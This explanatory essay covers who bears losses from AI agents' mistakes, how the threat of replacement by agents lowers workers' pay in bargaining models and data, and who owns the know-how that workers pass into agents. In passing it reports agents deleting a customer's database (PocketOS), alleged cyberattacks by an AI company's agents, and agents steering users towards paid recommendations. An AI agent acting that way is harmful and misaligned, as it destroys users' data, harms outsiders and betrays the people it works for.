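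Under an exception in the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's automated system can cancel the deal if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she hasn't benefited from the deal. This fits someone who types 20 rooms instead of 2 on a hotel's website, but it is doubtful whether it helps someone whose own agent made the mistake.

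UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, addressed automated systems more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. The other side can't rely on an action if that person couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or ought to have known.

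If the agent books 200 rooms for one traveller, the hotel should suspect a mistake and may not be able to hold her to the booking. If the agent books one room at the more expensive hotel, the hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake, and she has to pay. The rule therefore protects the user only against absurd actions. The model law shows how such a rule could work, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it.

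### Recovering the loss

These rules settle the user's position towards the hotel, but not whether she can recover her money from the maker of the host or the provider of the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is responsible for it, or whether the person who gave the authority had the right to do so. Signed records of delegation would give a court evidence, but the court would still have to decide what follows from them.

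In the best-known decided case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

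The case is a useful precedent against companies that blame their software, although it was decided by a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It is less relevant to agents that act for users, because the chatbot spoke for the airline and only gave information. Blycha and colleagues mention another case, *Mobley v. Workday*, that is closer to delegation. In July 2024, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. If the claim succeeds, the vendor could be liable for decisions that employers delegated to its software.

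Since 1 January 2026, under California's AB 316, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm had another cause or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Companies may also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that published accidents have put companies on notice. A company can be liable without having foreseen the exact mistake if it should have expected that kind of harm. After cases like the PocketOS deletion, it could hardly claim to be surprised when an agent destroys data.

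In January, Singapore published a voluntary framework for organisations that use agents. It asks them to limit an agent's access in advance and to keep people accountable for what the agent does. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers the destruction of private data, so it might help a user whose agent deletes her family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a hotel, or the loss of data that a business uses, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS.

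The duties of model providers are now also before a court. On 16 November, the State of California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns harm to outsiders, so even if California wins, the ruling might not settle what a user can recover when her own agent makes a bad purchase.

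### Why it matters who bears the loss

Economists generally recommend placing a loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Invented figures can show how this applies to the PocketOS accident. If an agent deletes the database of one customer in 1,000 each year, at a cost of €50,000, the expected annual loss is €50 per customer. A 48-hour delay on deletions would prevent 90% of these losses and cost the hosting company €1 per customer. Checking every access token would prevent as many, but cost each customer €30 in working time.

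If the hosting company bears the loss, it adds the delay, which costs €1 per customer, and covers the remaining €5 loss. If customers bear the loss, they check their tokens, which costs €30 each, and still lose €5. The same number of databases survive either way, but protection costs €29 more per customer when customers bear the loss. Control then also depends on each customer's diligence instead of being built into the system.

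In theory, this shouldn't matter if customers and the hosting company can bargain easily, because customers would offer a few euros each for the delay and the company would accept. But customers agree to standard terms, and many learn only after an accident that a delay is missing. The makers of hosts and models can also use those terms to pass losses on to customers, which removes their reason to build in even a cheap safeguard.

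Making one party pay for every loss has drawbacks. A user who never bears a loss has less reason to keep backups or write clear instructions, so courts often divide a loss between parties who were both careless. Blycha and colleagues warn that under strict liability, where a company pays even if it took reasonable care, companies that can't measure or insure the risk may decide not to use agents at all. That is a serious problem for a hospital or a small firm, but less so for a large provider that can spread the cost over millions of customers.

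A rule that made users responsible for everything they approved would let the maker of a host reduce its liability by tiring them with more prompts, even ones that nobody reads. It would also put the loss on people who often can't prevent it. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. A court could instead ask whether the prompt gave the user a fair chance to notice the problem. The prompt about three files would fail that test because it didn't name them.

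Liability is a poor safeguard against an agent's disloyalty, because the harm can be small and hard to notice. The owner of a deleted database can easily see the damage and has good reason to sue. The traveller who overpaid by €20 in Lisbon probably never finds out, and wouldn't go to court if she did. A duty to disclose commissions would give her some warning, but somebody would still have to check whether the payments change what the agent recommends. A regulator could check this by making the 800 test bookings, which she can't do herself.

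## Bargaining position: how replaceability by agents affects pay

An agent that an employer can leave to work alone can also weaken the bargaining position of people who do the same work, even if the employer doesn't buy it. Suppose a company with a bookkeeper tries out an agent that can enter invoices and chase late payments. The bookkeeper is better at both, so the company keeps her and doesn't buy the agent. But when she asks for a raise, her manager offers less than he would have a year earlier, because he now knows the company could get by without her.

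The bookkeeper's bargaining position has weakened. A party's bargaining position is how much of the gain from working together it can secure, given both sides' fallbacks. A fallback, which economists also call an outside option or threat point, is what a party gets if there is no agreement. The bookkeeper's fallback may be a job elsewhere or unemployment benefit. The company's fallback used to be leaving the job unfilled and is now using an agent.

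Her productivity hasn't changed. The company hasn't dismissed anyone or bought the agent, so statistics on layoffs or software purchases wouldn't show that anything had happened.

### The wage formula

Economists often model pay negotiations with a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed. Let y be what the employer gets from the worker's output, w her wage, u her fallback and a the employer's fallback. An agreement gains her w − u and gains the employer y − w − a. The two gains add up to y − a − u, whatever the wage. Nash's solution is the wage that maximises

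(w − u)^β × (y − w − a)^(1 − β)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the worker's bargaining weight. At the maximum, β(y − w − a) = (1 − β)(w − u), which gives

w = u + β(y − a − u)

She gets her fallback plus a share β of the joint gain.

In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of euros a year, the bookkeeper's work is worth y = 100, she could get u = 40 elsewhere, and β = 0.5. Without an agent, the company gets nothing if the job is unfilled, so a = 0 and her pay is 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. If an agent could do work worth 30 after its costs, then a = 30 and the joint gain falls from 60 to 30. Her pay falls by 15 to 55, even though she works as well and bargains as hard as before.

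Now suppose she also uses the agent, and it raises y to 130. The joint gain is 60 again, and her pay returns to 70. She produces 30% more for the same pay as before there were agents, while the company keeps 60 instead of 30. With u and β fixed, her pay changes by β times the difference between the rise in y and the rise in a, so she gains from an agent only if it adds more to her own work than to the company's fallback.

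If y is 100 and a rises above 60, no wage is acceptable to both her and the company, so the company replaces her. By then her pay has fallen to 40, so most of the drop in her pay can happen while she still has the job.

The formula is a simplification. Many employers don't negotiate and just offer enough to fill the post. β is then 0 and pay equals u, so a better agent doesn't change the worker's pay unless it changes what she could earn elsewhere. The threat of replacement matters most to people who earn clearly more in their present job than they could in another.

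Her fallback can also get worse if other employers use agents. With a = 30, a fall in u from 40 to 30 would cut her pay from 55 to 50. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people and cost 70% to 100% of the human wage to run. All decisions in the simulation follow fixed rules, so it can show how such competition might work but not how much of it workers face now.

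### Reliability and the employer's fallback

The value of a depends on how well the agent works without her. Let p be the share of the work it gets right. A year's work is worth v to the company if the agent gets all of it right, and costs the company L if it gets all of it wrong. Then

a = pv − (1 − p)L

Suppose v = 60, because even a perfect agent couldn't deal with the company's more difficult clients, and L = 240, because wrong payments are expensive. These figures are invented too.

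| Share of work right (p) | Employer's fallback (a) | Pay if y = 100 | Pay if y = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 47.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.99 | 57 | 41.5 | 56.5 |

An agent that gets 80% of the work right is useless as a replacement for the bookkeeper, and the company would rather leave her job unfilled than use a worse one. But the 80% agent may still be a good assistant if she catches its mistakes. If it raises her output to 130, her pay rises from 70 to 85. If the agent then improves to 99% and her output stays at 130, her pay falls to 56.5, less than she earned before there were agents. A better agent would probably make her more productive too, but her output would have to rise by another 57 to keep her pay at 85.

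A company can also strengthen its fallback by reducing the cost of the agent's mistakes. If it can reverse most wrong payments, so that L falls from 240 to 60, then a rises from 30 to 48 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and the bookkeeper's pay at y = 100 falls from 55 to 46. Backups, spending limits and contracts that make the agent's maker pay for errors protect the user, but they could also lower the employee's pay by making the employee easier to replace.

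For now, agents' inconsistency probably protects many workers whose mistakes would be expensive. The bookkeeper can also affect p, since her notes on awkward clients would help an agent do her job. *Labor as Capital* reports a survey experiment in which workers became less willing to document their work after learning that employers might use surveillance data to train AI.

### The threat of automation

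Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2021) builds this kind of bargaining into a model of the whole American economy. In each period, a firm with an unfilled post draws a random cost of automating it. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys a robot. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if it finds nobody, it can consider a robot again in the next period.

When the firm finds a worker, the two set pay by Nash bargaining. If they don't agree, the firm keeps the job open, and an open job is worth more to the firm if it may automate the job later. The possibility of automation therefore holds down wages even where no firm buys a robot. Leduc and Liu describe this as weaker bargaining power, but they fix the worker's bargaining weight at 0.5 throughout, so the whole effect comes from the higher value of an open job.

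The threat grows in a boom. Firms then struggle to hire, which would normally push wages up, but robots also become more attractive. The model offers an explanation for the old puzzle of why American unemployment and job vacancies swing much more than wages do. From 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people was about 37 times as volatile as real wages. The model reproduces that figure, while a version without automation gives about 9 times.

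The match at 37 is weak evidence, because Leduc and Liu fitted the model to the same data. The drop to 9 shows that the threat has a large effect in their model, but other factors could probably explain stable wages, such as employers' reluctance to change pay often.

The threat of automation can also create jobs. A position that a firm might automate is worth more to the firm, so it opens more positions and people find work more easily. Pay could therefore fall while employment rises. The model is about robots, and its estimates predate the use of AI agents. The same reasoning applies to agents, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

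In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), falling wages reduce the savings from automation, so firms automate less, but the people who keep their jobs may earn little more than the cost of the machines that could replace them. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives a similar result for workers who are perfect substitutes for AI, whose wage equals the price of AI. Workers whose skills complement AI gain throughout. Few real workers are perfect substitutes, since most jobs include some tasks that an agent does badly.

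### Working alone or assisting

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous AI, which can work alone, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise people. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. Autonomous AI can do the routine work, solve the exceptions or advise a person.

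They find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and non-autonomous AI the least knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI.

The wage formula suggests why. An agent that can only advise a junior bookkeeper raises her output, but the company still needs her, whereas it could manage without her if the agent could work alone. A senior accountant may be better off with agents that can work alone, because she can leave the routine work to several of them and spend her time on the exceptions, where her knowledge is most valuable.

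The choice between manual approval and full autonomy therefore affects pay as well as safety. On this theory, requiring a person to approve every payment would help the junior bookkeeper and reduce economic output somewhat. It would help her less if the company could assign the approvals to anyone. The paper analyzes AI agents theoretically and doesn't measure how any actual product affects pay.

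### Which tasks the agent takes over

The employer's fallback may also be a cheaper person who uses an agent. Suppose a newcomer with an agent could produce work worth 90 and would accept a wage of 40. The employer's fallback is then worth 50, and the experienced bookkeeper's pay falls to 45, even if nobody would trust the agent to work alone.

David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that a technology's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarise the theory in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). If a technology removes the tasks that need little expertise, an occupation may employ fewer people but pay them more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall.

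Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk in the United States over 40 years. According to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and wages, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and the number of inventory clerks grew by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Computers changed both jobs, so a job's "exposure" to a technology isn't enough to predict whether its pay will rise or fall. The comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't prove it, because it covers only two occupations and much else changed over those 40 years.

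Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the related argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that expertise earns a high wage only if an employer needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers in the United States typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

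They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000:

- A headset tells an untrained person exactly what to do. Mechanics' pay falls, even if airlines hire more of them, because the airlines no longer need the training they used to pay for.
- An assistant helps trained mechanics to diagnose difficult faults. This makes their training more valuable, but it also lets novices compete for work that only experienced mechanics could do before.
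- A training tool prepares mechanics to repair spacecraft. Demand for this work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so the newcomers don't take it from anybody.

The paper calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. It covers five types of technology: those that make workers faster, improve existing machines, automate work, let less expert people do expert work, and create new tasks. Only the last type is unambiguously pro-worker. The others can help some workers, but they can also lower the price of what workers produce, replace their expertise or bring in competitors.

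Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will more often be useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a system has to be almost flawless to replace a worker but not to help one. A stethoscope helps a doctor even though it doesn't catch everything, and the bookkeeper whose agent gets 80% of the work right benefits in the same way. The argument is a good one for today's agents in jobs where errors are expensive, but it gets weaker as agents become more reliable and companies find ways to undo agents' mistakes.

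### Pay under the threat of automation

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combines an American survey of workers with an index of how easily employers could automate each occupation. It finds that the threat of automation lowers wages even where employers haven't adopted the technology, and that experience adds less to pay in threatened occupations.

The effect was larger where unions were stronger, as the wage formula predicts. If the employer's fallback rises from 0 to 30, a worker with β = 0.3 loses 9 and one with β = 0.7 loses 21, because the second worker was getting a larger share of the joint gain. The second worker is still paid more afterwards, at 61 against 49.

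Arnoud compares occupations, so part of the result could come from something else that keeps down pay in easily automated jobs, such as competition from abroad. The study measures what people earn rather than what they ask for, so it can't show whether threatened workers demanded less or employers offered less. It also predates today's AI agents.

Byambasuren studies the same mechanism using German survey data on individual workplaces and a bargaining model in which labour-saving technology affects the firm's outside option. Byambasuren argues that standard models of automation miss this effect because they describe only automation that actually happens.

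### Young workers' jobs and everyone's pay

Most of the recent evidence is about AI in general rather than agents specifically. Researchers usually rate occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compare employment or pay between occupations with high and low ratings. These ratings don't distinguish an agent that does the work alone from a chatbot that helps someone write a letter.

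Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

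Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and exposed occupations as a whole still grew. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The trend in base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs at any age. Averages could hide a change, because a firm that stops hiring beginners but keeps its better-paid staff can raise its average pay without giving anyone a raise, so the researchers also looked at two narrower groups. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Among new hires, starting pay showed no clear link with exposure for young workers and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older workers.

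The pattern for people who stayed roughly fits the threat effect, but it is small, and the pattern for older new hires is in the opposite direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may have removed expert tasks from some jobs and simple ones from others, so that the effects on pay cancel out, or that pay is slow to adjust. Their data also leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, so they would not show an employer cutting a bonus. These forms of pay matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI.

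The wage formula can explain why the young would be affected first. Suppose that a = 45 and u = 40. A beginner whose work is worth 80 isn't worth hiring, because the joint gain is negative, while an experienced colleague who produces 130 keeps her job. Under the same formula, though, the colleague's pay should fall unless AI makes her more productive too, and base pay shows little sign of this. Perhaps many employers don't yet think that AI could replace an experienced person.

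### Evidence against an effect of AI

The Stanford researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish that AI caused the fall in hiring. When they adjusted for how many people in each occupation have a degree, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn at university. It may also correctly remove the effect of something else, such as the pandemic's disruption of education.

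The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. For 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 points among the young, which is statistically compatible with zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the payroll figures may not represent the whole country.

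Another problem is that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) places the start of the decline too early for generative AI to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. They reply that by November 2022 these occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and that young people's employment in them has kept falling behind since. This is a fair answer to the idea that the decline only reversed a temporary boom, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as remote work, which another study by Lambert and Schindler found explains much of the pattern.

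Economists at the investment firm Apollo found nearly the opposite of the Stanford result. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, with no statistically significant effect on employment. The threat effect would look like this, lowering pay without replacing anyone. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, and Apollo's economists call the result "early evidence".

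Ben Zipperer, a labour economist, thinks the sample is too small to be convincing. He also points out, in 凤凰网's report, that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and raise other people's pay. Pay in exposed jobs would then fall behind even if AI had not reduced it. Daron Acemoglu likewise sees no convincing evidence yet of an effect on wages, though he expects AI to affect wages more than employment in the United States.

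Other data on pay give conflicting results. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also finds slower wage growth in exposed occupations, but more than half of the difference already existed from 2015 to 2019, and the rest isn't statistically significant. Vesti.bg's *AI може да не е взел работата ви* cites data from the job site Indeed showing that advertised pay since 2021 has risen by about 46% in the most exposed occupations and 25% in the least exposed. That period includes almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were hiring heavily, so Indeed's figures don't necessarily contradict Apollo's.

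American workers' share of business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is consistent with a general loss of bargaining power, but the share had been falling long before anyone used AI agents, so the record low is weak evidence of how agents affect pay.

### A study of agents

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares job advertisements before and after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. After the release, firms with more exposure to agents advertised fewer jobs than other firms, but the pay they advertised did not fall. A firm one standard deviation above the average in exposure had about 1.4% higher growth in advertised pay over the next two to four months, or about 1% after adjusting for its industry and other characteristics.

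This result seems to contradict the threat effect, but a change in the mix of jobs could also explain it. Suppose a firm advertises ten junior jobs at $50,000 and ten senior ones at $100,000. If it drops one junior advertisement, its average advertised pay rises by about 1.8% on the study's logarithmic scale, although no job pays more. This explanation is plausible because the firms did advertise fewer jobs, and the Stanford data show a fall in hiring among the young.

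Advertised pay also doesn't measure raises for existing employees, whose bargaining position an agent would weaken first. Four months is a short time for pay to change in any case. So there is some evidence that agents reduce demand for new staff, but hardly any yet on whether they reduce the pay of employees who stay.

### Technology or institutions

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that blaming AI for workers' problems distracts from the real cause, the excessive power of employers (Zipperer 2026). In its view, technology mostly determines how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains, and American institutions for sharing them were weak before AI. The institute therefore recommends better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and low unemployment, and sees less need for policies specific to AI.

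The wage formula supports much of this. Social insurance and low unemployment raise u, and unions can raise β. If the company's fallback is 30, the bookkeeper earns 55. Raising u from 40 to 50 would increase her pay to 60, and raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase it to 61. Either change would restore a good part of the pay she lost because of the agent, without any rule about AI.

But technology can weaken her position while institutions stay the same, since it changes a. The institute nearly accepts this when it says that AI is threatening because power is unbalanced. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, offer a way to combine the two views. They argue that technology, globalisation and other forces have reduced workers' share of income mainly by reducing their bargaining power, which they measure by how much a worker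 would lose if she lost her job.

Institutions can also do less to raise a worker's pay in her current job as agents improve. If the company's fallback is 57, the joint gain is only 3. Raising β to 0.7 then increases the bookkeeper's pay only from 41.5 to 42.1, because even a strong union has only 3 to bargain over. Raising u to 50 leaves no joint gain, so the company replaces her. If the 50 is really available to her, she would still be better off than with 41.5, but the money would come from another employer or the state.

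The institute's advice is therefore most useful where employers still need their staff, which seems to be true of most experienced workers today. It is less convincing as a reason not to worry about more reliable agents. When asked what should happen if AI does devalue labour on an unprecedented scale, the Economic Policy Institute's economists answered differently, saying that the gains would go to whoever owns the AI and that ownership would have to be redistributed.

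## Who controls agents in the workplace

Ownership of AI also matters within a company. Suppose a bookkeeper spends a year teaching an agent how to handle the company's clients, including which ones always pay late in December and which would leave after a second reminder. The company keeps the agent when she leaves unless she owns it, in which case she can take it to her next job. Owning the agent therefore gives her more bargaining power, even though her work and the software are the same either way.

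### Three ways to hold an agent

- Employer's agent: the company buys it, connects it to its systems and decides what it works on.
- Worker-directed agent: the bookkeeper chooses the tasks and writes the instructions, but the agent works through the company's accounts.
- Portable agent: she pays for it herself and keeps its instructions and memory, so she can take it along when she changes jobs.

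Contracts and national laws vary, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| | Who sets its permissions | Who keeps its records and instructions | Who answers for its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's agent | The employer | The employer | The employer, which may blame whoever was supposed to supervise it |
| Worker-directed agent | The employer sets the limits and the worker chooses within them | Usually the employer | The employer towards customers, and the worker towards her employer |
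| Portable agent | The worker, but each employer decides whether to let it in | The worker | The worker if she is self-employed. If she is an employee, her employer answers to customers and may discipline her for using it |

A company can usually read and copy the instructions a bookkeeper writes for a worker-directed agent, and it can cut off her access on the day she resigns, even though the agent may feel like her own because she wrote its instructions. The company can't do this with a portable agent, but that agent is of little use at a new job if the new employer won't connect it to anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the connection technically easier but doesn't oblige anyone to allow it.

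### What ownership does to pay

The wage formula, w = u + β(y − a − u), illustrates what is at stake. Let the bookkeeper's output with an agent be y = 130 and her bargaining weight be β = 0.5. The amounts are again invented and in thousands of euros a year.

| Who has her know-how in an agent | Employer's fallback (a) | Her fallback (u) | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Only the employer | 60 | 40 | 55 |
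| Only the bookkeeper | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 65 |

If the employer captures the worker's know-how, it can manage much better without her, and her pay is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. If she alone has it, in an agent she can take to another job, other employers will pay more for her, and she earns 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80, although she produces 130 in both cases.

Files are easy to copy, so the bookkeeper and the company may well both end up with the know-how. She then earns 65, less than if nobody had put it into an agent. A right to take a copy with her is worth 10 to her, but that doesn't make up for the 15 she loses when the company has one. Her fallback of 60 also depends on few other bookkeepers having such an agent. If they all bring one, employers have no reason to pay extra for hers.

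Ownership also affects who is willing to improve the agent. Suppose an extra month of teaching would raise her output by 20 and cost 8.

A worker could spend a month teaching an AI agent, at a cost of 8, and raise what she and the company earn together by 20. If the company owns the agent, it could also earn 20 more without her, so her pay stays the same. She would lose 8 by teaching the agent in her own time, while the company would gain 12 by paying for the month. If she owns the agent and the teaching raises what she could earn without the company by 10, her pay rises by 15. She would then gain 7 if she bore the cost, and the company would lose 3 if it did.

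Grossman and Hart's argument about ownership implies that the agent should belong to the side whose effort matters more. A company can pay an employee to teach an agent for a month, but it can't easily tell whether she left out the most useful parts. The company therefore has a reason to give her some share in the result, even if it only cares about output.

### How know-how passes into an agent

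A company can transfer a worker's know-how to an agent by having staff write down how they do a task, or by having a model work it out from their emails, chats and documents. It can also use software to record workers' clicks and screens, or let the agent do the work and have a person fix its mistakes, so that the agent can learn from each fix.

Written procedures contain only what people can put into words, and recordings show what someone did but often not why. Corrections are probably the most valuable of the three to an employer, because they come from the cases where the employer still needed the worker. They are also the hardest for the worker to withhold, since correcting the agent is part of the job. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo that he wanted agents to "see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better the next time (iTnews, *Meta to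 start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*).

### Colleagues as skill files

On 30 March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a free tool called colleague.skill. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent follows to do a certain kind of work. The user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and presentations, and the tool produces an agent that imitates how the colleague worked and wrote. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that Zhou built it in four hours and wanted to preserve knowledge that is lost when somebody leaves a company.

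A gaming media company in Shandong province has an AI clone of a former employee, who agreed to it. The clone answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations. Someone at the company said it wasn't as smart as the man it was based on.

Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, objected that companies could take away people's jobs and keep using their skill files forever without paying them. The most conscientious employees have the most to lose, since detailed reports make better training material. Within days she published an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a skill file so that it still looks professional but no longer contains the useful parts. A company that demands skill files from unwilling staff may therefore get only generic advice. China Daily tested the tool on advice to open a feature article with a character in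 a specific, active scene. The tool replaced this with a statement that a feature can open in different ways, depending on the desired effect.

According to industry insiders whom Hou doesn't name, some companies require employees to submit skills, though nobody seems to have counted how many. The technology is still limited. In China Youth Daily's *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护* (2026), an internet technician calls most attempts to copy workers' experience "advanced AI search", and a programmer says they capture only the part that is repeatable and describable. The clone in Shandong handles tasks that most employees there could also do, so it probably does little to strengthen the employer's position against a skilled worker. A clone also stops learning once it is made, unless the company keeps giving it new material.

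### Meta's recordings

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional screenshots. According to memos reported by iTnews, the company's models were good at programming but performed poorly with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and needed examples of people using them. A spokesman said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May.

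Meta employees could not opt out of the recording at first. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks.

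Bosworth had assured a security engineer that the employee data was "tightly controlled", but another engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, Meta switched off the tracking programme within hours. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the pause on 22 June. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed.

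William Fitzgerald, who runs a communications firm for worker campaigns, called this "a historic win". But the petition alone had led only to the 30-minute pauses, and it took a leak to stop the recording. The protest may have had more influence on the promise to make any future version optional.

That promise would protect an employee's privacy more than it would protect her pay. The recordings would mostly capture skills almost everyone has, such as using a dropdown menu, and not what makes one engineer hard to replace. But they could make agents a little better at office work in general, which would give employers at Meta and elsewhere a stronger fallback when they negotiate pay. If one person in 10,000 opts out, the model learns almost the same from the rest, so opting out only affects the agent if a large group does it together.

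It isn't clear how much Meta learned from the data. NDTV reported that a manager told staff in July the company hadn't used the data for its latest models, while Bosworth said that month that the data had been more useful than expected.

### Who owns what a worker knows

ITWeb's *Did you just train your replacement?*, an opinion column, cites South African rulings that a worker's skills are part of her and that an employer doesn't own them just because it paid for her training. Such rulings protect u, because she can use her skills elsewhere. They don't clearly protect her against a rise in a, because judges developed the rule when employees took their know-how with them, whereas an agent lets the company keep a copy.

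Legal scholars in China disagree about what rights companies should have to workers' tacit knowledge, which people can use but hardly explain. Fan Wei argues in China Youth Daily that it belongs in principle to the worker. Chen Bing would let a company make reasonable use of it if it arose mainly from the company's resources and the worker's core duties, but would require consent and payment for anything more personal or creative. Chen Tianhao, whom Hou interviewed, wants companies and employees to settle ownership in their contracts. A contract would make ownership clear, but an applicant with little bargaining power will usually sign what the company offers, long before she knows what her know-how will be worth.

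每日商报's *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (2026) reports a related case decided by a Hangzhou court. A company trained an AI system on recordings of a performer's voice and, after the performer left in 2024, used the artificial voice for a virtual character. The employment contract gave the company all intellectual property from the job. The court held that this didn't include the right to one's own voice, since the public could still recognise it, and ordered the company to stop, apologise and pay 20,000 yuan.

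The ruling helps people who can be identified from their work. It would probably not help the bookkeeper, because nobody could recognise her from the way an agent chases invoices. In a legal study of "employee distillation" summarised by ITWeb, Yang Chen finds that privacy law, copyright, trade secrets, personality rights and contract each seem to protect workers but fail on closer inspection. He recommends notice, real consent or bargaining, limits on use, and compensation.

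### The work left over

Workers are willing to hand some of their work to AI agents. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work, they favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent.

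Employers often make the choices that the survey asked people about. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. The paper's own study follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

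Output per developer rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, but it did not approach double until the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Code changes also became larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

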